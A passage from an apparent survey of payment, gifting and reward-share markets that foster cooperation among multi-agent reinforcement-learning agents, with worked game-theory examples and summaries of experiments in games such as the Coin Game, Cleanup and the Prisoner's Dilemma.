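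In the Coin Game, Schmid stopped the switching between phases by steadily lowering the exploration rate. The buyer's incentive stays the same, but the buyer is less likely to discover that it could get the same service for free. Rare exploration kept Goll and colleagues' agents cooperating in much the same way.

The same effect may have contributed to the good results in the Conflict game. In the thesis version, the exploration rate fell to 0.0001 within the first 500 steps. Over the remaining 3,500 steps, an agent would make a random choice about once in every three runs. A buyer that had settled into paying would therefore rarely have tested what happens when it stops. An experiment that kept exploration higher, or restarted it after cooperation had formed, would show how much of the cooperation depends on low exploration.

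Memory offers a sounder solution. Suppose the agents play the game in the payoff table repeatedly, and agent 2 returns to action 1 permanently as soon as agent 1 fails to pay. Paying forever is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$ to agent 1. Withholding payment once gives it 4, then 0.5 per round, for a total of $4 + 0.5\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Paying is better whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 2/7 (about 0.29), so even a fairly impatient buyer should pay. But the seller has to see whether it was paid last time. Agents in Schmid's Coin Game can't, so they respond to missed payments only by slowly relearning what their actions are worth.

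### Letting the seller see the offer first

A seller that sees the offer before it acts can choose its action based on that offer. In the payoff table, agent 2 would take action 2 if it saw an offer of 1, and action 1 if it saw none. Agent 1 would then get 3 by offering and 0.5 by not offering, so it would offer even if the game were played only once.

Kölle, Rietdorf and Schmid (2022), in *Decentralized scheduling through an adaptive, trading-based multi-agent system*, built a market on this principle. Their agents have computing jobs to run and share a limited number of processor cores. Each job has a length and a priority, and the agent receives a reward equal to the priority when the job finishes. A trade works as follows:

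1. An agent with a waiting job makes an offer for a core, stating the payment and the number of steps until it is due.
2. At the next step, the current owner of the core sees the offers and accepts one or declines them all.
3. If the owner accepts, the buyer's job gets the core, and the environment records the promised payment.
4. When a job on that core finishes, the environment settles all the recorded payments at once. A core may have changed hands several times by then, so each agent in the chain receives or pays its net amount.

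A core with no job on it belongs to an auctioneer, a fixed program that gives it to the highest bidder. These chains only redistribute the reward from finished jobs, so they are budget-balanced. If a buyer withholds its offer, the owner keeps the core, so the buyer no longer gets the service for free.

The main test mixed frequent, long, low-priority jobs, which tied up the cores, with rare, short, high-priority ones. Kölle and colleagues scored each job by dividing its total time in the system, including waiting, by the time it needed to run. A job that runs for 5 steps after waiting 10 scores 3, and the best possible score is 1. Over ten runs, high-priority jobs scored well below what they did with the auctioneer alone when agents could trade, even though the auctioneer also favoured those jobs when it assigned idle cores. The agents had learned to sell cores that were busy with low-priority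 jobs.

Kölle and colleagues argue that cooperation is more stable in their system than in the 2018 action market, because nobody can exploit a seller's habits. The logic is sound, but the experiments compare trading with no trading, and never the two kinds of offer in the same environment. The rewards complicate matters further. The part of an agent that makes offers gets a reward equal to the job's priority as soon as an owner accepts, and with fixed prices this reward doesn't subtract the payment. It is therefore trained to make successful offers whatever they cost, and the fixed-price results can't show that buyers who bear the cost would keep offering. (In one variant with free prices, the part that sets the price does have the payment deducted.)

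Seeing offers also has a cost, which Kölle and colleagues acknowledge as "increased overhead" without measuring it. With four agents and three job slots each, the owner of a core may face 12 offers, which makes 13 options including refusal. An agent that owned all four cores would have $13^4 = 28{,}561$ ways to respond. It also has 125 ways to make offers for its own three jobs, since each can go to one of four cores or none. A single network that decided everything together would have to choose among about 3.6 million combinations. (The paper's own table gives ten times as many, but its factors multiply to the smaller number.)

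Kölle and colleagues avoided this by splitting each agent into small networks, one for each core it might own and one for each job slot, so that no network had more than 13 options. The split agents scheduled high-priority jobs better than agents built from two larger networks, and did better still when networks with the same task shared their parameters. In the smaller test with two agents and two cores, an undivided agent came second to the split one. It had learned to trade with itself, since the same network made and accepted the offers.

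An explicit acceptance step doesn't always improve what agents learn. In the simulation of *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents exchange goods, and the environment normally completes a trade whenever two nearby agents make compatible offers. Letting agents accept an offer directly made the decision simpler and guaranteed the exchange, but the agents learned less rational behaviour. Barter differs from the action market because both goods change hands together, so no buyer can get something for free. Even so, the result shows that a rule that seems better in theory can lead agents to learn worse behaviour.

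How much the extra step matters depends on the task. A job occupies a core for several steps, so an owner loses little by waiting one step for an offer. In the Coin Game, an agent standing next to someone else's coin can take it immediately. To use an offer, the agent would have to wait without knowing that one was coming, and would again have to rely on the buyer to pay.

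## What happens when agents hold shares in each other's rewards?

In the action market, a buyer gains by not paying whenever the seller would take the named action anyway. In the shareholder market, agents hold shares in each other's rewards instead of paying for specific actions, so each gains when the others do well. Schmid took the idea from listed companies, where shareholders want the company to succeed because they receive part of its profit.

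### How agents trade shares

At each step, an agent can either offer to sell shares in its own reward or offer to buy a share from a specific agent. An offer to sell is open to everyone, because an agent competing for scarce resources needs all its rivals to hold back. Once two offers match, the buyer receives a dividend when the seller next earns a positive reward.

Agents can sell shares in their rewards, but Schmid and colleagues argue that agents with a lot at stake will give shares away. Suppose two agents need the same machine, and only one of them can finish its job in time. Agent 1's job is worth 5 and agent 2's is worth 1. If they race for the machine and each wins half the time, their expected rewards are 2.5 and 0.5.

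Now agent 1 gives agent 2 a 30% share for free. If agent 2 steps aside, agent 1 finishes for certain and keeps 3.5, while agent 2 gets 1.5. If agent 2 raced, it would expect only 1.25 (half of 1.5 plus half of 1). So agent 2 steps aside, and both are better off.

In Schmid's experiments, a share expired after one dividend. One dividend is enough in the simulated factory where he compared the two markets with 4, 8 and 16 agents, because an agent there earns its whole reward at once when it finishes a job. In Cleanup, a share in another agent's next apple would give little incentive to keep the river clean. Schmid suggests that shares could last longer, even across episodes, or that agents could resell them, but he tested neither.

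His thesis is also inconsistent about the size of the dividend. In the text, it is a fixed fraction of the seller's reward, but in the accounting rule, it is the number of shares multiplied by a fixed amount. An agent that receives a fraction of the seller's reward gains whenever that reward increases, while an agent owed a fixed amount only needs the seller to earn enough to pay it.

Schmid's shareholders don't bear losses either, because an agent pays dividends only out of positive rewards. This is a serious gap in the Coin Game, where an agent that took another's coin would bear none of the victim's loss, even if it held a large share in the victim.

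The main advantage of a market in shares over the action market is that nobody has to observe or judge behaviour, because the market function uses only the offers and the rewards. An agent with a share in the harvest would gain nothing by firing its cleaning beam at clean water, because no additional apples would grow.

However, holding shares in rewards requires someone to know what those rewards are. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies agents that can see each other's actions but not each other's rewards, and has each agent estimate the others' outcomes from its own rewards. These estimates work as well as the true rewards in some settings but not in others. They may be good enough to make an agent considerate, but a market needs reported rewards to calculate dividends.

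### How large a share removes the dilemma

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0, and let each agent give the other a share $s$ of its reward. Agent 1 then receives

$$r'_1 = (1-s)\,r_1 + s\,r_2$$

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 3 by cooperating, since both earn 3. By defecting, it earns 5 and keeps $5(1-s)$, while its share in agent 2 yields nothing. Cooperating is at least as good when

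$$3 \ge 5(1-s), \quad\text{so}\quad s \ge 0.4$$

If agent 2 defects, agent 1 earns nothing by cooperating but receives $5s$ from agent 2. By defecting it gets 1. Cooperating is at least as good when

$$5s \ge 1, \quad\text{so}\quad s \ge 0.2$$

Both conditions hold from $s = 0.4$ upwards. At exactly 0.4, the payoffs are:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
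| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

An agent facing a cooperator is indifferent between cooperating and defecting at this point, and any larger share makes cooperation strictly better. Shares don't change the total reward in each cell.

With shares between 0.2 and 0.4, an agent does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. Game theorists call this game Chicken. It has equilibria in which one agent cooperates and the other exploits it, so a share that is too small can end mutual defection without producing mutual cooperation.

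### The smallest transfer that works

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, turned this threshold into a measure of how hard a dilemma is. They consider a dilemma resolved when cooperation is dominant for everyone. In the simplest version, each of $n$ agents gives away the same share $s$ and divides it equally among the others:

$$r'_i = (1-s)\,r_i + \frac{s}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

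The symmetrical self-interest level is the largest fraction of its own reward that each agent can keep while the dilemma stays resolved. It is 0.6 for the game above. It is never below $1/n$, because agents that keep $1/n$ all receive an equal share of the total reward, and cooperating always raises that total under Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma.

Their own examples use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting gains an agent 1 and cooperating gives the other agent 3. Suppose there are $n$ agents, and each agent's cooperation benefits all the others equally, by 3 in total. By cooperating, an agent gives up 1, of which it would have kept $1-s$. In return it receives $s/(n-1)$ of the others' gain. Cooperation therefore pays when

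$$\frac{3s}{n-1} \ge 1-s$$

With $n$ agents, each can keep at most $3/(n+2)$ of its reward, which is three quarters with two agents, a quarter with ten and about 3% with a hundred. The others gain as much as before, but each agent's stake in any one of them shrinks.

Agents may be able to keep more of their own rewards if they can choose whom to share with. Willis and colleagues define the general self-interest level as the largest share that every agent can keep, at least, when any pattern of transfers is allowed. If the agents stand in a ring and each one's cooperation helps only one neighbour, every agent can keep three quarters of its reward and give the rest to the agent whose cooperation it depends on, however large the ring. If an agent's influence reaches everyone but halves with each step around the ring, the level falls only to 3/7, and agents need to share only with their two nearest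 neighbours.

Willis and colleagues find the best pattern with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. The program requires every agent's payoff for every combination of choices, and the number of combinations doubles with each added agent. It took 0.02 seconds to run for 8 agents and 86 seconds for 17.

A pattern of shares that resolves the dilemma may still strike some agents as unfair. If agent 1's rewards are three times as large as agent 2's, the two earn 9 and 3 under mutual cooperation. Agent 1 must give away half its reward, because keeping more would tempt it to defect. If each agent gives half its reward to the other, both end up with 6. Yet agent 2 would cooperate for a transfer of only 0.5, so 4 of the 4.5 it receives from agent 1 are not needed as an incentive. Willis and colleagues suggest putting this excess into a fund that pays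 only agents that cooperated. For example, the fund could pay 2 to each agent, leaving them with 8 and 4.

### Measuring the level by training

Nobody can write down the full payoff table of a game like Cleanup, so in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, the same four researchers estimated the self-interest level by experiment. They trained independent PPO agents on their own rewards, starting with one agent and adding the others one by one. Then they continued training while lowering, in stages, the fraction of its own reward that each agent kept. The self-interest level is the largest fraction at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best total at any stage.

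Starting with selfish agents makes the test harder because they have to unlearn their habits. The table shows average totals from five runs with seven agents. In the game Commons Harvest, a patch of apples dies once an agent takes the last one.

| Fraction of own reward kept | Commons Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

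The researchers estimated the level at between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Cleanup, so agents had to give away roughly 70% of their rewards. In one Cleanup run, three agents initially cleaned the river at the start of each episode but left as soon as apples appeared. After training with shared rewards, one of them cleaned full-time, harvested nothing, and got all its reward from its shares in the other agents' rewards.

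These figures are approximate because they depend on the statistical cutoff and on the agents' earlier training. The statistical test counted a total as worse if the p-value was below 0.1, and the Cleanup total at 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06. At the more common cutoff of 0.05, the Cleanup estimate would have been one step higher. Agents that had trained only on their own, and so had no selfish habits towards others, learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more than the estimated level.

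A good result by this measure can also be far from the best possible. In Commons Harvest, one agent alone on the map earned more than all seven combined, even after they had learned to share.

In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing didn't help. It has five agents and several types of mushroom, some of which reward only the agent that eats them while others benefit the group. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same type grow, so even a selfish agent does well to eat those that benefit everyone, and the game is not the social dilemma it appears to be. Agents trained from scratch failed to learn this because the benefit came so much later, and no transfer of rewards would fix that learning problem.

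### Do agents learn to trade shares unaided?

In the experiments on self-interest levels, the researchers decided how much the agents shared. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) left more of that decision to the agents. Their Prisoner's Dilemma gives each agent −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Cooperation becomes the dominant strategy once each agent holds at least a third of the other's reward.

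They compared five designs:

| Design | Combined reward learned |
|---|---|
| No shares | −4 (both defect) |
| The environment splits all rewards equally | −2 (both cooperate) |
| Agents choose at each step whether to share, and share equally if both agree | −4 |
| Agents trade shares in blocks of 50% | −2 |
| Agents trade shares in blocks of 10% | −2 |

Optional sharing failed because agents decided whether to share when they chose their move. An agent that wanted to defect against a cooperator could refuse to share at that step.

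In the two trading designs, agents kept their holdings from one step to the next, and holdings changed only if both agents agreed. An agent therefore couldn't withdraw its share before defecting. These rules also make it easy for agents to start sharing, because while both defect, each gets −2 whether or not they have swapped shares. Once they have swapped enough, cooperation pays better, and neither can undo the swap without the other's consent.

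However, learning was slow. With blocks of 50%, the agents first drifted into mutual defection and began to cooperate only much later. With blocks of 10%, they ended up holding around 60% of each other's rewards, well above the required third.

Kölle and colleagues also used small versions of Cleanup. With two agents on a seven-by-seven map, one started in the river and the other near the apples. Before each episode, each agent chose how much of its own reward to keep, in steps of 20%, and the higher choice applied to both, so either agent could prevent sharing by choosing 100%. They learned to share, and the agent in the river became the cleaner. Without shares, they earned very little. With three agents, one learned to clean when they could hold shares, but none did without them.

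So agents can learn to trade shares without being told to, at least in tiny groups, but the rules made this much easier. Agents always swapped shares one for one, so they never had to work out what a share was worth. The small Cleanup map also made the division of labour obvious, since the agent by the river had almost no chance of earning anything alone. Kölle and colleagues leave open whether agents can always find a stable allocation, and suggest adding a broker that sets prices.

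In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee et al., 2020), agents adjust their shares by trial and error instead of trading them. Each agent begins by keeping 99% of its reward. It tries a slightly different division for a while and moves away from that division if its results get worse. In five-agent Cleanup, this raised both total and individual returns compared with selfish training, and agents took turns cleaning. In the Coin Game, two agents came close to full cooperation, but they sometimes went back to taking each other's coins before cooperating again. The agents could revise their shares at any time, and during one such relapse both were putting much more weight on their own rewards.

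### Why would a selfish agent give up enough?

Gemp and colleagues argue that agents end up better off if they start out selfish and change their shares only when they are doing badly. But their agents follow this rule because the designers built it in, so an owner could install a different rule in their own agent and leave the sharing to the others.

Willis and colleagues argue that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a self-interested agent that expects mutual defection gains by signing an agreement that makes everyone cooperate, even if it has to give away most of its reward. They concede that this argument fails in Chicken. With their payoffs, an agent that expects the other to cooperate can get 4 by defecting, so it has no reason to sign an agreement that would give it 3.

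Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent may prefer to give away a smaller share of its reward than mutual cooperation requires. Suppose each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Agent 1 gives agent 2 a 30% share of its reward, receives no share in return, and defects. Agent 2 then gets 1.5 by cooperating (30% of 5) and 1.3 by defecting (its own 1 plus 30% of 1), so it cooperates. Agent 1 keeps 3.5, which is more than the 3 it would get if both gave 40% and cooperated. Both agents are better off than under mutual defection, but their total is 5 instead of the 6 they would get by both cooperating.

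With three or more agents, staying out of a reward-sharing agreement becomes attractive. In Willis and colleagues' three-agent game, defecting gains an agent 1, and cooperating gives 1.5 to each of the others. If all three agree to share rewards, each gets 3. But if only two agree, and each gives the other 40% of its rewards, both cooperate and get 1.5, which is more than the 1 they would get if everyone defected. The third agent then defects and gets 4, so it does better by staying out if it expects the other two to go ahead. An agreement that takes effect only if all three sign would remove this incentive, but a market of separate trades between pairs has no such condition.

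In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) observed this kind of free-riding among six agents in Cleanup. They divided the agents into three teams of two, and each agent's reward was a fixed mixture of its own reward and its team's average. When the team average made up 60% of the mixture, only one team split into a full-time cleaner and an apple picker. An agent on another team kept leaving the river to pick apples, relying on that cleaner. At 80%, two teams each supplied a cleaner, and the average reward rose from 250 to 299.

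### Does a large share weaken the incentive to work?

Sharing part of the reward can work better than sharing all of it. Radke and colleagues also trained the six agents with all rewards shared equally, which gave an average reward of 230. When each agent received 20% of its own reward plus 80% of the group average, the average reward rose to 306, about a third more. Under this second scheme, each agent kept a third of its own reward in total, because its reward also counts toward the group average.

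In the run that Radke and colleagues describe, four of the six agents that shared everything cleaned the river and only two picked apples, while the group that earned more reward had two cleaners and four pickers. The extra cleaners were already receiving a sixth of the reward for every apple, so they had little reason to try picking any themselves. Radke and colleagues suspect that agents also learn less well from a reward shared among many. Picking an apple adds only a sixth of a point to the picker's own reward, which the agent can easily miss among the changes caused by the other five.

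*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* reports a similar result and explains it in a similar way. In both Commons Harvest and Cleanup, agents did best at the estimated self-interest level and somewhat worse when they shared everything. At that level in Cleanup, an agent's own apple was worth twice as much to it as another agent's, compared with two and a half times as much in Radke and colleagues' best mixture with the group average. Schmid and colleagues likewise found that, with eight agents, higher dividends made outcomes less efficient.

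These are problems of learning. An agent that understood the game perfectly would still pick an apple for a sixth of a point, since the game doesn't penalize moving or picking. If work used energy or computing time that only the agent paid for, giving others a large share of its reward would weaken even a perfect learner's incentive to work. Shareholders would then have to pay part of the costs as well as receive part of the reward.

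## How large must a payment be, and who sets it?

A share in another agent's reward grows or shrinks with that reward. If the reward doubles, a 40% share doubles too. A fixed payment stays the same, so someone has to choose it well at the start and notice when it is no longer the right size.

For a trade to benefit both sides, the price has to be more than the seller gives up and less than the buyer gains. In the Coin Game, an agent that leaves a coin alone gives up 1 and saves the coin's owner 2, so any price between 1 and 2 benefits both. At Schmid's price of 1.25, the seller gains 0.25 and the buyer 0.75.

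In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by at most 2 and raises the other's by at least 3, so a price between 2 and 3 always works.

### What the designer has to know

To fix a price in advance, the designer has to know how much the seller loses by taking the action and how much the buyer gains from it, and both depend on the situation. With a discount factor of 0.9, a coin six steps away is worth only about 0.53 to the rival, and the owner loses about 1.06 if the rival takes it, so a price of 1.25 is too high. That price is also too high if the rival would have taken the coin only half the time, because its retreat then saves the owner an expected loss of only 1.

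If every reward in the Coin Game is multiplied by $k$, the acceptable price range becomes $k$ to $2k$. A price of 1.25 stays within that range only while $k$ is between 0.625 and 1.25, so a 25% increase in rewards eliminates the seller's gain. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the range, because its limits depend only on differences between rewards.

### Gifts of a fixed size

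The simplest way to give agents some say is to let them decide whether to pay, while the designer fixes the amount. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with ten deep Q-learners in Harvest, the game in which a patch of apples dies once someone takes the last one. Agents could fire a beam that removed a rival for 25 steps, or a second beam that split a gift of 1 among everyone in range. A gift had no conditions attached. Lupu and Precup compared three rules for who bears the cost:

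- **Zero-sum:** the giver loses 1.
- **Fixed budget:** each agent can give away 40 per episode at no cost to itself.
- **Replenishable budget:** an agent can give away 1 for every two apples it collects, again at no cost.

Without gifts, the agents went through a slump from roughly episode 1,500 to 3,500, when they stripped the patches bare. They recovered by shooting each other often enough to leave fewer agents picking apples. Neither kind of budget prevented the slump. With zero-sum gifts, returns barely fell and reached their final level nearly 2,000 episodes earlier.

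Payment for restraint probably explains only a small part of this success. While exploring, agents sometimes gave gifts at random and lost 1 whenever anyone was in range. Lupu and Precup believe that, to avoid these losses, agents learned to shoot whoever stood in front of them, and so became good shots before apples ran short. For most of the slump period, these agents fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifts, but removed more rivals.

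Lupu and Precup also tested the agents with both beams switched off. For a while, those trained with zero-sum gifts harvested more sustainably than the others, which suggests that the gifts had encouraged some restraint. Eventually they became as greedy as the others, and the agents stopped giving under all three rules.

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, proved that gifts can't last in a game that agents play only once. Suppose each of $N$ agents gives away an amount $g_i$, which the others share equally:

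$$r'_i = r_i - g_i + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} g_j$$

Agent $i$ controls only the $-g_i$ in the last two terms. Whatever the others do, it gets $g_i$ more by giving nothing. So no Nash equilibrium includes a gift, and the game keeps the equilibria it had before, at least those without randomised choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents still defect. Repeated games can gain new equilibria, because an agent can make its behaviour depend on whether it received a gift.

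Gifts can still influence which equilibrium learners reach when a game has several. Wang and colleagues tested this in the Stag Hunt, where two agents each choose to hunt or forage. Each gets 2 if both hunt, and a forager always gets 1. An agent that hunts alone loses 2, 6 or 10, depending on the version. Both hunting and both foraging are equilibria, but learners tend towards foraging because hunting yields less than foraging until the partner hunts reliably. Wang and colleagues let deep Q-learners make zero-sum gifts of 10 and ran each version 1,024 times.

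| Version of the Stag Hunt | Runs ending in joint hunting, without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Loss of 6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Loss of 10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Loss of 6, three agents | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Loss of 6, four agents | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Loss of 6, ten rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most when hunting alone was risky, but about four in five runs still failed. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to gifts reducing the risk of hunting. This explanation is doubtful, because the recipient gets the gift whether it hunts or forages, so on average the gift doesn't make hunting more attractive relative to foraging.

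In their mathematical model of learning, an agent's update depends on the cost of the gifts it gives but not on the gifts it receives. While gifts are common, this cost makes any action without a gift look better than average. An agent that already favours hunting then favours it more, before losses from hunting alone can discourage it. The gift must be large for this to work. A gift of 10 is five times the reward for a successful hunt, and Wang and colleagues found that the amount must grow with the risk.

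Researchers still use fixed gifts. In *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026), the designer sets the amount, and agents decide at each step only whether to give it. They make this decision separately from choosing a move, so giving doesn't replace a move.

### Learning how much to give

Ordinary reinforcement learning is badly suited to finding the right payment. The recipient may need several episodes to learn from a payment and change its behaviour, but the payer's learning rule optimises reward only within the current episode. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a method called LIO, in which the payer takes the recipient's learning into account.

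Besides its policy, each LIO agent has an incentive function. This is a neural network that takes in what the agent observes and what the others just did, and outputs a reward for each of them, between 0 and a fixed maximum. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and reward each other.
2. Each recipient updates its policy, using its ordinary rewards plus the incentives it received.
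3. The agents play another episode with the updated policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function in the direction that would have raised its own ordinary reward in the second episode.

Write $\theta_j$ for the numbers that define recipient $j$'s policy and $\eta_i$ for those that define giver $i$'s incentive function. With learning rate $\beta$, the recipient's update is

$$\hat\theta_j = \theta_j + \beta\,\nabla_{\theta_j} J_j(\theta_j, \eta_i)$$

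where $J_j$ is its expected return including incentives, and the gradient $\nabla$ is the direction of steepest increase. Because the new policy $\hat\theta_j$ depends on $\eta_i$, the giver can trace the effect of its incentives through the recipient's update:

$$\nabla_{\eta_i} J_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \left(\frac{\partial \hat\theta_j}{\partial \eta_i}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat\theta_j} J_i$$

Here $J_i$ is the giver's return from the environment alone. The first factor measures how a small change in the incentives would have changed what the recipient learned. The second measures how much that change in the recipient's policy would help the giver.

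The Prisoner's Dilemma makes this concrete. Yang and colleagues use payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when only one agent defects. An agent always gives up 1 by cooperating, and the other always gains 2. If the giver pays $\eta_C$ for cooperation and $\eta_D$ for defection, the recipient's probability of cooperating changes in proportion to

$$\eta_C - \eta_D - 1$$

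The giver gains whenever the recipient cooperates more, so its updates raise $\eta_C$ and lower $\eta_D$. Once $\eta_C - \eta_D$ exceeds 1, the recipient moves towards cooperation. Yang and colleagues use this argument to prove that two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation, and their simulated agents came close to it.

They also tested LIO in the Escape Room, where one agent can earn 10 by leaving through a door, but only if enough others pull a lever. An agent loses 1 for moving to the lever. Over 20 runs, groups of two and three LIO agents came close to the best possible totals of 9 and 8. Independent learners never found the solution. Agents that could give rewards as an ordinary action sometimes found it, but their results varied widely between runs.

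In two-agent Cleanup, one LIO agent learned to clean the river while the other picked almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Their combined reward approached that of agents trained centrally on the joint reward. The payer learned to pay more for shots that removed waste than for shots that missed. It later began paying for misses too, probably because its partner had stopped missing and it no longer had misses to learn from.

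### Who pays for the incentives?

The proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves out what the giver spends. Nothing in the update stops $\eta_C$ from rising past 2, the most that the other agent's cooperation is worth. If both agents cooperate and each gives the other 1.5, both learn from a reward of 0.5 although the environment gave each −1. The three extra units are the kind of newly created reward that Schmid objected to.

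Yang and colleagues include a cost for giving, but only when training the incentive function. They argue that the policy shouldn't bear a cost it didn't cause. They gave this cost a weight of 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.0001 in Cleanup and 1 in the Escape Room, though agents in the Escape Room learned from it at a tenth of the usual rate. A higher weight can push incentives to zero before recipients have had time to respond to them.

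The agents that gave rewards as an ordinary action had to pay the full amount. LIO's advantage over them may therefore come partly from paying less for the rewards it gave, as well as from its better learning method. A comparison in which both kinds of agent paid in full would separate the two effects.

In its basic form, LIO also requires the giver to know the recipients' policies and how they learn. A decentralised version that estimates those policies from observed behaviour also solved the Escape Room, though more slowly. The giver still had to know what the others observed and what rewards they received. Recipients can't refuse an incentive, and a giver can exploit this. When Yang and colleagues paired one LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent defected while paying the other to cooperate.

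The designer still has to choose the maximum incentive. Yang and colleagues set it at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in the other games, so that it could outweigh anything an agent loses by cooperating. To choose these limits, they had to know roughly how large those losses were.

### Payments that follow the rewards

A maximum payment chosen for one scale of rewards can be too low for another. DRIVE, the method in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, avoids fixed amounts by having agents exchange differences between their rewards.

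The paper shows what goes wrong with fixed amounts using MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens with a fixed reward value $x$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation adds $2x$ to each agent's reward. If only one agent defects, it loses $x$ and the cooperator gains $x$. With $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, and $T$ and $S$ for the lone defector and its victim, cooperation is always at least as good as defection when

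$$x \ge P - S \quad\text{and}\quad x \ge \frac{T-R}{3}$$

For Yang and colleagues' payoffs, $x$ must be at least 1, the value used in the experiments. If rewards grow by even 10%, a token of 1 is too small.

Under DRIVE, suppose that agent 1 has done at least as well as it expected and reports its reward $r_1$. Agent 2 makes no report of its own and has averaged $\bar r_2$ so far in the current round of training. Its reply, the gap $\bar r_2 - r_1$, changes agent 1's reward by that amount and its own by the opposite amount:

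$$r'_1 = r_1 + (\bar r_2 - r_1) = \bar r_2$$

$$r'_2 = r_2 - (\bar r_2 - r_1) = r_2 + r_1 - \bar r_2$$

So agent 1 ends up with its neighbour's average, whatever it earned itself. With payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, an agent that keeps defecting against a cooperator drives the cooperator's average down to 0. The defector then gets 0 and the cooperator gets 5. The paper's proof that cooperation becomes the dominant strategy relies on this swap. The penalty for a first defection is much milder. If the cooperator has been averaging 3, the defector gets 3, about what it would have earned by cooperating.

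The rule also applies equally to exploitation and honest success. If an agent in the Coin Game earns a reward of 1 by collecting its own coin, and the other agent has averaged 0.3, the first agent keeps only 0.3 and the other receives 0.7 for doing nothing.

With several neighbours, DRIVE can also create reward. The reporting agent uses only the lowest reply, but every neighbour adjusts its own reward. If an agent earns 5 next to three neighbours that each average 0, it loses 5 and each neighbour gains 5, which adds 10 to the total. Using the lowest reply does keep the penalty from shrinking as the group grows.

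The researchers tested DRIVE in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve. They trained each method 20 times for 4,000 rounds of ten episodes and changed the rewards in four ways:

- a steady rise to five times their original size
- a decay to about 2% of it
- a tenfold increase from the start, with further steps later
- a wave that shrank over time and repeatedly brought rewards close to zero

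With unchanged rewards, DRIVE and MATE cooperated about equally well in the larger games, with DRIVE slightly better in the four-agent Coin Game and MATE slightly better in Harvest. When rewards changed, DRIVE kept its level of cooperation under the first three patterns. Under the wave, cooperation dipped when the rewards nearly vanished and then recovered. LIO maintained cooperation in the four-agent Coin Game but did significantly worse elsewhere. MATE maintained it only under the steady rise in Harvest, and sometimes did worse than learners without payments.

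MATE's failure when rewards shrank is surprising, because a token of 1 was then more than large enough to satisfy both conditions. The tokens may have been so large compared with the other rewards that agents neglected the task, much as Schmid's agents did when they passed reward back and forth.

The theory behind DRIVE covers only changes that affect all agents equally and at the same time. If apples become more valuable to one agent but not to its neighbours, their rewards are no longer comparable, so the gaps between those rewards are no longer meaningful.

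Because DRIVE relies on agents' own reports, a defector that sends none keeps its full reward of 5. The paper argues that such an agent loses the benefits of exchange, but a defector earns more than its victim, so the reply it misses would have reduced its reward. An owner could therefore exploit the others by switching the reports off.

### Prices that emerge from barter

In the methods described so far, the designer, the payer or a formula determines the amount. In a negotiation, both sides set it together. Economic theory predicts that a side gets a better deal if it is more patient or less averse to the risk of talks breaking down. When many agents trade, competition also limits what each can demand.

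DeepMind's experiments in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* show learners finding prices in such a market. Five apple farmers and five banana farmers, drawn from a population of 16 independent learners, move around a map for 1,000 steps. Apple farmers harvest apples easily and bananas with difficulty, but get a reward of 8 for eating a banana and 1 for eating an apple. Banana farmers have the opposite skills and rewards. An agent can offer up to three of one fruit for up to three of the other, and nearby agents see the offer.

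An apple farmer gains from any price above an eighth of a banana per apple, and a banana farmer gains from any price below eight bananas per apple. All the available offers, from three apples for one banana to one apple for three bananas, lie well within this range, so knowing that both farmers must gain is not enough to determine the price.

When both fruits were equally common, the agents first traded at one for one, briefly gave three apples for two bananas, and settled on three for three. When apple trees were twice as common as banana trees, they settled on three apples for two bananas. Across a wider range of conditions, apples cost more when apple trees were scarce and less when they were plentiful. Prices also varied across the map when the two fruits grew in different regions, and some agents learned to buy fruit where it was cheap and carry it to where it was expensive.

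The trading rules helped agents find these prices. When several offers were acceptable, the environment chose the most generous one, so an agent that undercut its competitors traded first.

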